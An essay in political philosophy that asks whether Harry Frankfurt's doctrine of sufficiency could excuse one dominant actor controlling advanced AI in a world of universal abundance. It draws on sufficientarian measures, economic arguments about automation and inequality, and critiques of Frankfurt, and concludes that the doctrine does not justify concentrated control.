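# Whether Unequal Control of AI Matters if Everyone Has Enough

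## What are the doctrine of sufficiency and the world of AI abundance it is applied to?

The doctrine of sufficiency is the view that it matters morally whether everyone has enough money, not whether everyone has the same amount. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set it out in 1987 and returned to it in his 2015 book *On Inequality*. He argued that a gap between two people does not matter morally in itself if the poorer one has enough for a good life. Many people today do not have enough, so in existing societies the doctrine is mainly a reason to help them. Advanced AI raises the possibility of a world in which everyone already has enough.

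Suppose machines come to do nearly all the work so cheaply that every person is rich by the standards of the 2020s, with good housing, good medicine and plenty of free time. This is universal abundance. Suppose also that there is a dominant AI actor, a single company, state or group whose control of the most capable AI would let it prevail over all others combined. Nobody is short of anything that money buys, but the dominant actor has enormously more than everyone else. Is anything wrong with this world, and if so, what?

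### Equality, priority and enough

Egalitarians think it is bad or unjust in itself for some to have less than others, so they would object to this world, where nearly everybody has vastly less than the party at the top. The objection may be weak, and the benefits of abundance may outweigh it, but it applies even if the people with less are comfortable.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, with no cut-off point. Prioritarians weight each person's gains by how well off that person is, without comparing people with one another. For this reason, *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) classifies the view as a variety of utilitarianism. A prioritarian does not object to inequality in itself, but would still prefer the next unit of wealth to go to a rich person rather than to the far richer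 owner of the machines.

Sufficientarianism is the family of theories that give a threshold of "enough" a basic role, and Frankfurt's doctrine is its best-known member. The threshold may be a level of money, welfare or capability (what a person is able to do and be). Most sufficientarians hold both a positive thesis, that it is especially important that people reach the threshold, and a negative thesis, that no further distributive principle applies once everyone has reached it. In *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, a critical notice of Frankfurt's book, Rondel (2016) points out that only the negative thesis challenges egalitarianism, because almost all egalitarians agree that it is bad when people lack enough and that such people should have priority.

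Only the negative thesis can excuse great inequality under universal abundance. Everyone there is above the threshold, so the positive thesis no longer applies to anyone, and it doesn't address inequality above the threshold. Someone who holds only the positive thesis can add an egalitarian or prioritarian principle for people above the threshold and still object to the gap between them. To conclude that the gap needs no justification, one must accept the negative thesis, that no such principle applies there. Basili and colleagues report that virtually all sufficientarians accept the positive thesis and a large part of them accept the negative one.

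Even the negative thesis allows some complaints about inequality. Rondel imagines a world of millionaires and billionaires in which the billionaires dominate the millionaires, and he finds egalitarianism compelling in that world. Frankfurt could accept this complaint but reply that it gives only a derivative reason to object to inequality, based on what inequality causes.

### Two measures of sufficiency

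Economists have turned the doctrine into rankings of whole societies, and the formulas make the negative thesis easy to see. Let xᵢ be what person i holds and t the threshold. The simplest measure is a head count:

H = the number of people for whom xᵢ ≥ t

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, define a sufficientarian ranking in this way: one allocation is at least as good as another exactly when at least as many people have enough in it. The other measure adds up how far people fall short:

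G = the sum, over all people, of max(0, t − xᵢ)

The head count and the summed shortfall can give different answers about people below the threshold. Suppose t = 10, one person has 9 units, another has 2, and there is one unit to give away. Under the head count, it should go to the person with 9, who would then have enough, because the person with 2 would still be below the threshold after receiving it. Under the summed shortfall, it makes no difference who gets it. Basili and colleagues note that even some defenders of sufficiency reject the head count as a guide to redistribution. They also work out a version of the shortfall measure that gives first priority to whoever is furthest below the threshold.

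Differences in holdings above the threshold don't affect either measure. With t still at 10, society A holds 12, 12 and 12, while society B holds 12, 12 and 1,000,000. Society C, in the last column, divides B's total equally.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 1,000,000 | about 333,341 each |
| People at or above 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total shortfall below 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
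| Gap between richest and poorest | 0 | 999,988 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots of holdings | 10.4 | 1,006.9 | 1,732.1 |

A and B are equal on both measures. An egalitarian has a reason to prefer A, because nobody there has less than anybody else. A prioritarian prefers B, because the third person gains 999,988 units while the other two have 12 either way. Each unit gained by someone so well off counts for little, but it still counts. The square roots in the last row are one way to represent this, since they keep rising as a person's holding grows, but by less with each further unit.

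Society C matters because it is unclear which comparison fits the AI case. If the extra wealth can exist only with one actor in charge, the choice is between A and B, and the prioritarian chooses B, the concentrated society. If the machines would produce as much under wider ownership, the choice is between B and C, and the egalitarian and the prioritarian both choose C. The two sufficiency measures rank all three societies equally, so they give the same result whichever comparison is right.

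Chambers and Ye trace this indifference to four conditions, which they prove only head counts meet. First, the ranking must be complete and consistent. Second, it must ignore who holds which share. Third, whether a change for some people is an improvement must not depend on what the unaffected people hold. The fourth condition, which they call sufficientarian judgment, applies when everyone starts with the same amount. If a change in Alice's holding then makes society worse, no change in Bob's can make up any part of the loss.

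Chambers and Ye call sufficientarian judgment strongly egalitarian, and it looks like a rule on behalf of the badly off. Combined with their other principles, though, it allows at most two grades of holding, enough and not enough. Suppose there were three grades, good, middling and bad, and everyone was at middling except Alice, who had dropped to bad. Raising Bob from middling to good would be an improvement whatever Alice held, so it must be one here, but sufficientarian judgment rules that out. A principle adopted out of concern for the worst off therefore leads to indifference to everything that happens among people who have enough. Weakening the principle so that Bob's gain can make up for part of Alice's loss, but never all of it, avoids this result. Rankings that compare the worst-off person first, and then the next worst off, satisfy the weaker version and place B above A.

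Basili and colleagues stress that before anyone can apply either measure to numbers like those in the example, somebody has to decide what people should have enough of, as well as what counts as enough. They set their own threshold over combinations of capabilities, so a person with a great deal of money can still fall below it.

### Why abundance and concentration might arrive together

Abundance would make any material threshold easy to reach. Its link to concentrated wealth is less obvious, since growth has raised wages for much of modern history. The Stanford economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel (2025) offer an explanation in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns.

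Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. Capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, has needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to swing it, so the return on each hammer falls as owners accumulate more of them. Meanwhile, each hour of work becomes more valuable, and wages rise. An owner who saves more raises her own income but lowers other owners' combined income by more, and workers gain. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulation shrinks capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when it enlarges that share. In rich countries, capital's share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

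Robots that can do everything a worker does would stop the correction. They would remain useful however many there were, because they would not need workers to operate them. Returns on capital would hold up as it accumulated, the owners' share of income would rise towards 100%, and wages would no longer counteract the growing inequality.

Income would then be distributed like capital, which is shared far less equally than wages. Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, they give figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They can imagine an income figure of 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa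 in 2014. If the rich continue to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, the figure would keep rising. Some of the best returns are already closed to small investors, as private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

All this assumes that capital becomes a gross substitute for labour. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen under what they call full automation, where capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn very high wages, but production would not depend on them.

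Trammell and Patel themselves stress that the historical evidence points the other way, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital does not readily replace labour, at least in the United States. If some valued things still require people, AI could greatly increase the demand for human work, and labour's share of income might even rise. The economist Brian Albrecht, replying in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), therefore put how easily machines can replace workers first among the factors in the argument. Another reply, Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, rests on the prediction that people will keep wanting some things, from art to podcasts, because a human made them. Trammell and Patel's argument can allow for some of that, as long as buyers find the machine-made version close enough that they do not rapidly shift their spending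 to the human one. Nobody knows whether they will. The past estimates come from machines that needed operators, so they are weaker evidence about machines that do not.

The mechanism also explains concentration better than it explains abundance for everyone. Output per head may rise sharply while people with no capital and no wage receive none of it. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment and put underused labour to work on it. Universal abundance therefore also requires either high pay for the remaining human work or large transfers from the owners of capital.

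By itself, the mechanism leads to a small class of owners, those who start out richest and save most, rather than to a single owner. The closest Trammell and Patel come to describing a dominant actor is a country that attracts so much capital that it outgrows the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

### Income, ownership and control

Stratechery asked whether it matters that people do not own the robots if they can have every material thing they want. That question is about ownership, but an actor with "more" than everyone else might instead have more income or more control over AI. Income is what a party receives and can spend. Ownership of productive assets is title to the machines, data centres and land that yield the income. Control over AI is the power to decide what the systems do, for whom, and what they refuse to do.

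Ownership can be far more concentrated than income. Trammell and Patel observe that two firms grow between 60 and 80 per cent of America's carrots, with hardly any effect on the distribution of income. If a state owned all capital and shared out the proceeds equally, ownership would be as concentrated as possible, but incomes would be perfectly equal. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property in an automated world would be to keep what they call "real power" widely spread, and that taxing the rich and handing out cash would not achieve this unless capital itself changed hands.

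Control of AI can also be separate from ownership. Millions of shareholders may own a company while a few managers instruct its models, and a government may command systems that belong to someone else. A ruling group with an obedient robot army would not need popular support to put down a revolt, even if many people owned shares in the factory that built the robots.

Frankfurt stated his doctrine about money, so it applies most directly to income and wealth. The million units in society B might be a bank balance or the means of directing every advanced AI system in existence, and H is 3 and G is 0 in either case. Control makes an actor dominant, and an actor could have that control while earning a modest income.

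No one is close to such control in late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in November that the best public models of two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were tied at about 174 on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, instead considered Google Anthropic's main rival. Leads have also been short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

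## What did Frankfurt argue, and what did he mean by enough?

Frankfurt set out the doctrine in "Equality as a Moral Ideal", a 1987 essay in the journal *Ethics*. A revised version, *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, forms the first part of *On Inequality* (2015). In both, he argues against economic egalitarianism, the view that it is desirable that everyone have the same amount of income and wealth. Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal"*, says the argument has become a standard objection to egalitarianism. Rondel complains that hardly anyone holds the view Frankfurt attacks, since philosophers who debate what to equalize do not propose money.

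Frankfurt has four arguments, and they fare differently once everyone has enough.

| Argument | 1987 essay | 2015 book | Does it apply if everyone has enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about equality alienates people from their own needs | p. 23 | pp. 9–15 | Yes |
| Equal shares need not produce the most satisfaction | pp. 26–30 | pp. 17–34 | Yes, but it only rebuts a case for equality |
| Equal shares can kill people when resources are scarce | pp. 30–32 | pp. 34–40 | No |
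| Poverty disturbs people, not inequality | pp. 33–37 | pp. 40–47 | Yes |

### Alienation

Frankfurt argues that caring about having as much money as other people is alienating. A person deciding how much money to seek should start from what she cares about and what her plans will cost. If she starts from other people's bank balances instead, she leaves out her own needs and ambitions. Critics of equality often make a different objection, that governments can maintain it only by repressing liberty, but Frankfurt leaves that aside.

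Mulligan illustrates the point with Sophie, who plans her life around having a certain amount of some good and gets exactly that amount. Then she finds out that Bill has more. Her plan has still succeeded, so if she is now unhappy, she is unhappy about getting what she planned for. Bill may also have wanted more than he got, or given up more to get it.

Frankfurt also thinks the appeal of equality has kept philosophers from working out how much is enough. This is harder than calculating an equal share, which takes one division, because it requires an account of what people need.

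The alienation argument applies fully when everyone has plenty. Sophie would have everything she needed for her plans, so if she minded how rich the dominant AI actor was, she would be letting someone else's wealth spoil a life that was going well.

Even so, this is advice about what to want. Rondel, following the political theorist Robert Goodin, objects that it does not tell anyone how to design fair institutions. Tax officials can compare incomes without losing touch with what they want from life. In a review of *On Inequality*, Weithman (2016) rejects an unstated step in Frankfurt's argument, that people are entitled to exactly what they should be concerned to receive. Even if people should care only about having enough for a satisfying life, respect for them as equal citizens might still entitle them to equal shares, which they need not think about as long as institutions provide them.

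Weithman seems right about this, because an heir who has plenty and never thinks about a bequest is still wronged if the executor keeps it. Weithman thinks Frankfurt could defend the missing step with his essay "Equality and Respect", where respect means responding to each person's particular needs, but anyone who distributed resources on that basis would have to know people about as well as parents know their children.

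### Diminishing marginal utility

The economist Abba Lerner gave a well-known argument for equal incomes. If each extra dollar brings a person less satisfaction than the one before, and everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same amount, then a dollar does more good for a poorer person. Suppose satisfaction equals the square root of the number of dollars a person has. Two people with $16 and $4 have a total satisfaction of 4 + 2 = 6, while two people with $10 each have a total of about 6.3. Moving money from the richer person to the poorer one raises the total until both have the same amount.

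Frankfurt denies both assumptions. People differ widely in how much they enjoy things, and illness or temperament limits what some can enjoy. He also doubts that money becomes less valuable as people get more of it. People tire of particular goods, but they can then spend their money on something else.

Lerner had offered a proof that money must bring diminishing returns. He reasoned that a sensible consumer buys the most satisfying things first, so any extra income goes on things she had rejected as less satisfying. Frankfurt's counterexample is buttered popcorn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that popcorn and butter cost a dollar each, and someone gets 2 units of satisfaction from plain popcorn, 1 from butter alone and 10 from the two together. With one dollar she buys plain popcorn and gets 2. The second dollar, spent on the butter she had rejected, adds 8, more than the first dollar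 did.

Something similar happens with anything too expensive to buy without saving. The last dollar needed may be worth more than all the dollars saved before it, because it lets the saver buy the thing. Frankfurt calls such a point a utility threshold, and gives the example of a collector who finds the last item in a set. Lerner's proof doesn't account for these cases, because the consumer had never rejected the expensive thing but had been unable to afford it.

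The 2015 version adds an argument about inflation. Redistribution does not increase the supply of goods, so when the poor have more to spend, prices rise and people in the middle can buy less. Their loss offsets the gain to the poor. The argument assumes that producers do not make more when prices rise, and it would be least convincing in a world where machines could make almost anything cheaply.

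Frankfurt shows that the value of extra money does not have to fall at every step, but Lerner's conclusion depends only on a general tendency. According to course notes from Pomona College, economists infer this tendency from behaviour such as buying insurance. People accept a small certain loss to avoid a large unlikely one, which makes sense if a dollar is worth more to them when they have few. Frankfurt's examples of popcorn and stamp collections are compatible with this, since the value of extra money can rise at some steps and still fall overall. Differences between people do not undermine Lerner's conclusion either, if nobody can tell who enjoys money more. Giving extra to one person is then as likely to favour the wrong person as the right one, so equal shares remain the best bet.

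Even if Frankfurt wins this dispute, he has removed only one reason to favour equality, without giving any reason to think that inequality among comfortable people is harmless.

### Forty units for ten people

Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to live, and there are only forty units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, everyone dies. If eight people get five units each, those eight live. Frankfurt says it would be "morally grotesque" to insist on equality in such a case.

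He also uses the example against the view that inequality is justifiable only when it benefits the worst off, since the two people who die gain nothing from the survival of the others. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can answer this by ranking outcomes by how people's lives go, not by how many units they hold. Two people die whatever happens, so she can look at the third-worst-off person, who lives under one distribution and dies under the other, and choose to save eight.

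Frankfurt then adds a forty-first unit. Giving it to one of the two people who have nothing would not save that person, who needs five. Someone might as well keep it in reserve, throw it away or give it to a person who already has enough. Frankfurt concludes that it can be acceptable for some people to have more than enough while others have less than enough.

The example refutes the view that only equal shares matter. Most egalitarians also care whether people live, so they can agree to save eight and give everyone an equal chance by choosing the eight by lottery.

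The example no longer applies under universal abundance. With 500 units, equal shares give everyone fifty, so nobody has to die for the sake of equality. Giving nine people five units each and the tenth 455 also keeps everyone alive, but Frankfurt's point about scarcity gives no reason to prefer that division, or even to be indifferent between the two.

### The gap between the well-to-do and the rich

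Frankfurt suspects that many people who feel that large economic inequalities are wrong are reacting to poverty rather than to inequality itself. In the cases that come to mind, the people with less are also poor, and poverty is bad no matter what anyone else has. To separate the two explanations, he considers the large gap between the very rich and the well-to-do, where no one is poor. He says this gap causes us no moral uneasiness at all, although it would if inequality itself disturbed us.

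He finds further evidence in the way egalitarians live. Many of them think they have roughly enough money for what matters to them and pay little attention to people who have more. He says they would be appalled if their children grew up caring about such comparisons.

Any defence of inequality when everyone has plenty relies mainly on this argument, because it applies directly to that case. The alienation argument supports it by explaining why a comfortable person should not mind having less than others.

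Frankfurt's evidence is a single comparison, between the well-to-do and the very rich, and his report of how people feel about it. The comparison leaves out domination as well as poverty, because well-to-do people in today's democracies can usually vote, change jobs and take a billionaire to court, which limits the power the very rich have over them. A reader who feels no unease about the gap may be responding to the absence of hardship or to the absence of domination. Rondel imagines a world where billionaires dominate millionaires, so there is domination without hardship, and the unease returns. Frankfurt can call this a derivative reason to object to inequality, but then his example cannot show how people would feel about a rich population living under a dominant AI actor.

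### Contentment as the meaning of enough

Frankfurt explains what he means by "enough" in section VII of the 1987 essay, starting on page 37. Sometimes "enough" marks a limit, as when an angry person says "I've had enough!" and any more would be unwelcome. In the doctrine of sufficiency, it means a person has met a standard, and more may still be welcome. A person has enough money if she is content with having no more than she has, or if it is reasonable for her to be.

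In other words, he argues, she has enough money if she does not, or cannot reasonably, blame her troubles on having too little. This may be because her life is going well, or because it is going badly for reasons that more money would not fix, such as a lack of love or a sense that life is meaningless.

Frankfurt's standard for enough is well above subsistence. He says people are not generally content to live on the brink, and that someone with barely enough to get by does not have enough. The standard also varies from person to person, because people's plans cost different amounts.

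For Frankfurt, a contented person might still enjoy what more money would buy, and might even give up some leisure to get it. But she has no active interest in getting more. She doesn't resent her circumstances or go out of her way to improve them. Frankfurt compares her to a man who deeply and happily loves a woman who is altogether worthy. Nobody would ordinarily criticise him because he might have done even better.

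In footnote 24 of the essay, Frankfurt leaves open whether a person must be content to have enough, or whether it only has to be reasonable for her to be content. He says the choice makes no difference to his discussion, but it makes a large difference to who has enough. If she must actually be content, an entrepreneur with an insatiable interest in money never has enough, however many billions she makes, while a poor person who is content because she expects little already does. If her contentment only has to be reasonable, somebody has to say what is reasonable.

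Two changes in the 2015 version favour the second reading. Frankfurt now says that a contented person's money meets his "reasonable expectations of life", and he moves a warning about people who settle for too little from a footnote into the main text.

On either reading, someone whose life is going badly for reasons that money cannot fix still has enough money. If a dominant AI actor forbids a rich man to publish what he thinks, and no sum would buy him permission, his problem is not a lack of money. Everyone could therefore have enough in Frankfurt's sense while many people had good reason to be miserable.

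### Chung's critique

Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, argues that this account of enough undermines the forty-unit example. Five units only keep a person alive, so by Frankfurt's own standard, the distribution that saves eight people gives none of them enough.

Chung supposes that the ten people still need five units each to live, but need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units to be reasonably content. Frankfurt had suggested responding to scarcity by giving enough to as many people as possible. Forty units of medicine can make at most six people content, and only if all of it goes to the first six. The other four then die, although two of them could have lived if the first six had received only the five units each that they needed to survive.

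Adding up how far people fall short of contentment does not help us choose between distributions. The ten people need 82 units between them to be content, so handing out 40 leaves a shortfall of 42, whether six people are content, eight are barely alive, or everyone gets four units and dies.

Frankfurt has a partial reply to Chung's objection in the 1987 essay. He says that giving enough to as many people as possible is especially compelling when "enough" is the amount a person needs to avoid catastrophe, and he offers the example as such a case. The main text of the 2015 version omits this sentence, which leaves him more exposed to the objection. He can also say that his account of contentment is about money in general, and that the right amount of a life-saving drug is a separate matter. But then the example of the forty units illustrates a rule about survival, and he still needs to explain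 how that rule fits with the one about contentment.

Chung considers one repair from the philosopher Robert Huseby, which sets two thresholds, survival and contentment, and gives priority to people below the lower one. This saves eight. Chung objects that it can also waste resources. Suppose one person has seven units and is content, another has none and needs five to live, and one more unit becomes available. Huseby's rule gives it to the second person, who dies anyway. This objection seems weak, because Huseby can give priority to benefits instead of units, and a unit that doesn't help the dying person is not a benefit.

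Another repair, suggested by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work, is to set the rule aside whenever it conflicts with a principle nobody could reasonably reject, such as not letting more people die than necessary. Chung points out that egalitarians can add the same exception to equal shares, and then they save eight people too. He concludes, it seems rightly, that scarcity gives no particular reason to prefer sufficiency to equality.

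He also criticises Frankfurt's treatment of a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. In the city, the disabled child would get better treatment and be less miserable, though still not happy, while the healthy child would find life disagreeable. In the suburbs, the healthy child would thrive, but the disabled child would not get the better treatment. The healthy child has more to gain from the suburbs than the disabled child has from the city. Nagel thinks that equality is a reason to choose the city. Frankfurt replies that the disabled child's need is urgent because the child does not have enough, not because the other child has more.

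Chung points out that one child has enough in the suburbs and neither does in the city, so a rule of giving enough to as many people as possible favours the suburbs. Even if the healthy child would remain content in the city, one child would have enough in either place, and the rule would give no reason to move there. To favour the city, Frankfurt would have to give priority to the worse-off child even when this does not give that child enough. Chung thinks the doctrine would then be virtually the same as prioritarianism.

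Frankfurt drops Nagel's family from the main text in 2015, but he says there that it is generally reasonable to give higher priority to people in need, and that moving someone closer to a threshold can help. An extra unit of medicine is useless to someone who will die anyway, but a child benefits from having less pain. So he can choose the city for Nagel's family if he accepts some priority for the worse off among people who lack enough. Unlike a prioritarian, he does not have to extend that priority to people who have enough. Chung's critique damages the doctrine as a guide to scarcity but does not affect the negative thesis, which is the part that a defence of inequality under universal abundance depends on.

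### What Frankfurt does not claim

Frankfurt denies that economic inequality matters in itself. If a gap in wealth had no effect on anybody's status, power, health or relationships, he would see nothing to object to, though an egalitarian still would. Objections based on those effects are derivative, and he accepts that they can be strong. In 2015 he told *Princeton Alumni Weekly* that inequality may be undesirable for various reasons without being inherently bad.

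Frankfurt himself lists several of these reasons. Inequality may damage fellow feeling, give some people more status and political influence than others, or keep people from using their opportunities. He also allows that aiming for equality might be the most practical way to give everyone enough.

The 2015 version opens with more criticism of excessive wealth than the 1987 essay did. Frankfurt disagrees with President Obama that income inequality is the defining challenge of the time, and says the deeper problem is poverty. But he also accuses the very rich of "economic gluttony" and says the aim should be to reduce excessive wealth as well as poverty. Gluttony means having far more than one needs, whatever other people have, so he can object to it without objecting to inequality. His complaint would still apply to someone who owned all the machines in a world without poverty, although part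 of what offends him is the sight of deprivation next to excess.

He also warns that the rich may use their advantage to gain improper influence over elections and regulation, and he calls for laws to prevent this. Those laws would work only if the government could enforce them against the rich.

Large amounts of money can bring power, prestige and other competitive advantages. Frankfurt also concedes that a person who is likely to have to compete for these cannot work out how much is enough without considering how much her competitors will have. She could therefore fall below the threshold without losing any money if a rival became much richer.

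The doctrine is about money. Elsewhere in the book, Frankfurt also denies that equal rights, respect or opportunity are valuable simply because they are equal, but he does not say that having enough money makes up for lacking them. He softened his main claim slightly between the two versions. In 1987 he wrote that inequality among people who all have enough would be "of no moral consequence". In 2015 he wrote that it would be "of no special or deliberate concern", which leaves room for it to matter a little. Rondel found no noteworthy difference in substance between the book and the earlier essays, and Frankfurt still said in 2015 that inequality is not in itself morally objectionable, so he probably changed only the tone.

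As Weithman notes, Frankfurt insists in the book that his arguments have no political implications. Anyone who wants to use them to defend a particular distribution of power needs further premises.

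## How does the doctrine become a defence of one dominant AI actor?

Frankfurt's doctrine bears on control of AI only if someone adds two premises. One is about how rich AI will make people, and the other is about whether control over AI counts as one more possession. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI will lift everyone above the threshold.
2. Above the threshold, inequality has no moral weight in itself.
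3. Control over AI is one of the things whose unequal distribution then has no weight.
4. Therefore, one actor's dominance is not objectionable on grounds of distribution.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its second step is Frankfurt's negative thesis, and the rest draws on recent writing about AI and wealth, mostly by bloggers and forecasters who were answering other questions.

### How little of the new wealth it would take

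Much of the first step's plausibility comes from simple arithmetic, which the blogger Scott Alexander set out in January 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that anyone not already rich when AI took over all work would belong to a "permanent underclass". If the economy grows 100-fold, as it did over the Industrial Revolution, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings would depend on charity and welfare, but Alexander calculates that redistributing 1% of wealth would keep them as well off as they are now. After million-fold growth, which he associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough.

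These figures follow from the size of today's economy relative to the future one. If the economy is 100 times larger, everything that people have now amounts to one hundredth of the total, so giving away that hundredth would replace all of it. The same reasoning works for other guarantees:

s = kn / g

Here g is how many times larger the economy has become, n is how many times larger the population has become, and k is the amount guaranteed to each person, as a multiple of today's average. The result, s, is the share of the total that the guarantee uses up. Alexander's figures correspond to k = 1 and n = 1. With the population unchanged, larger guarantees cost the following shares:

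| Growth of the economy | Today's average for everyone | Ten times today's average | A hundred times today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 200-fold | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The 200-fold figure comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, and predicts what would follow. In its economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even with strict limits on AI.

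Alexander's 1% keeps people as well off as they are today, which is good mainly for the comfortable readers he had in mind. Most of the world's population now lives below Frankfurt's threshold, because the global average is well below what a middle-class American lives on. A more generous guarantee would still take a small share of the economy after million-fold growth, but guaranteeing everyone a hundred times today's average would use up the whole economy after 100-fold growth.

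If population grew as fast as the economy, the share needed for the guarantee would never fall. Alexander raised this problem in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. With artificial wombs and robot nannies, one person could have a million children, so somebody would have to limit how many children qualified for a basic income. The guarantee also stays cheap only if k stays fixed, and k may rise if people come to want things that take ever more resources, such as ever longer lives.

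Alexander compares his 1% with the share of American income already redistributed, about 2% through charity and 25% through government. Strictly, he is comparing wealth, which people hold, with income, which they receive every year. The comparison works if both figures are shares of annual output, since 1% of output after 100-fold growth would pay everyone today's average income, though people might not hand it over.

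In related work on how people might share the world with digital minds, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman point out that a small part of vast resources could fully satisfy some human interests. Suppose Ana needs ten units to be as healthy, well housed and free as she could wish, while Ben wants to build as many monuments as possible. If there are a million units, Ana can have her ten and Ben can have 99.999% of what he would have had without her. Splitting the total equally would halve the number of monuments Ben could build without making Ana any better off.

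This is a claim about cost, while Frankfurt's negative thesis is about what people can complain of. Someone could agree that Ana's needs are cheap to meet and still think she is entitled to half. The low cost also doesn't favour a single owner, because Ana's ten units are just as affordable if a thousand people own the rest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander uses the prospect of a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone" to argue for a negotiated slowdown in which rival countries and companies would all gain.

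AI executives have promised people a share of this surplus. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, talks of a "universal high income". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long been interested in a universal basic income, and his company originally limited investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. All further profit would go to its non-profit arm. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the plan may have been to build superintelligence, earn nearly all the money in the world and pay most of it out as a basic income. He thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and he was dismayed when OpenAI announced plans around the end of 2024 to change the arrangement.

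If that was the plan, it would have combined very concentrated control with payments to everyone, making it the closest real precedent for the world the argument describes. But a promise to pay people supports only the argument's first step. It gives no reason to think that people who are paid have no further claim to a say over the AI.

The timing of the payments also matters. Alexander warns that people in the first industries affected by AI, possibly a great many of them, could have a very bad time before the economy has grown. Power could become concentrated during the same period. The AI Futures Project expects that, if companies keep racing and keep their AIs obedient, a tiny group or even one person will control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Many people would still lack enough, so the negative thesis would not yet apply. The argument could therefore excuse an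 actor's dominance over a rich population, but not how the actor became dominant.

### From money to control

The third step goes beyond Frankfurt, who wrote about income and wealth. The technology analyst Ben Thompson comes near it when he asks in Stratechery about owning the robots. Trammell and Patel had called for a steep worldwide tax on capital to prevent extreme inequality. Thompson thinks the worry behind their proposal is that people will be unhappy knowing somebody else has more, which he calls human but perhaps not rational. This is close to Frankfurt's argument about alienation.

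Thompson asks about owners in general, though, and does not defend putting one party in charge. He doubts that such capable AI would stay under human control, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably as abundance approaches. Other critics share these doubts. *Dos Capital* lists unstated assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's forecast, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone keeps respecting property claims, however large. *On Owning Galaxies* regards the belief that today's shares will one day buy moons and galaxies as a failure of imagination. If these critics are right, a person's wealth in an automated world would depend on the wishes of whoever or whatever controlled the AI, and ownership would be a poor guide to who had power.

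The fact that a controlling stake in an AI company is a valuable asset doesn't show that the doctrine applies to control. Frankfurt saw nothing wrong in itself with some people's assets being worth more than others', but assets worth the same amount can carry very different powers. Suppose two people each own $10 billion of shares in the only company with advanced AI, and one has 60% of the votes while the other has none. Frankfurt's reasons for not minding large fortunes apply equally to both people and have no bearing on the votes.

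A more ambitious defender could extend the doctrine to every good, so that what matters is having enough of each. Control would then have its own threshold, but the first step shows only that everyone has enough money. A dominant actor can by definition prevail over everyone else combined, so other people may have almost no control over AI, and the defender would have to show that this is enough.

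The defender might reply that control over AI matters only for the goods that AI provides, so people who have plenty of goods lose nothing by not having control. This is true of some kinds of control, since few people want to run a power station as long as the lights stay on. But AI that could do every job could also staff the police, the courts and the army, and people have reasons unrelated to their standard of living for wanting a say over those institutions. To complete the third step, the defender would have to show that none of these reasons matters once people are rich.

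Control also differs from wealth because economic growth does not create more of it. After million-fold growth, a dominant actor could give everyone today's average income and keep 99.9999% of the total. But if it gave everyone else enough control to overrule it, it would no longer be dominant. The low cost of meeting human needs therefore makes the first step more plausible, but not the third.

### Just, acceptable or best

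Even if all four steps are sound, they show only that one actor's dominance is not unjust as a distribution. However comfortable people were, they could still object if the actor had stolen its rivals' AI models or lied to the public about what it was building. They could also object to what the actor did with its power.

To show that the dominance was acceptable all things considered, a defender would also need to answer the objections that aren't about distribution, such as the loss of freedom and the danger of leaving so much to one party's judgment, or show that the benefits outweighed them. The doctrine doesn't help with this, because Frankfurt accepts that inequality can have bad consequences.

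Alexander may seem to go this far. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an Astral Codex Ten post also from January 2026, he considers a future in which a few oligarchs capture everything, and tells readers, "Even if you end up there, you'll be fine." He points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. He writes that the worst case is that you own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

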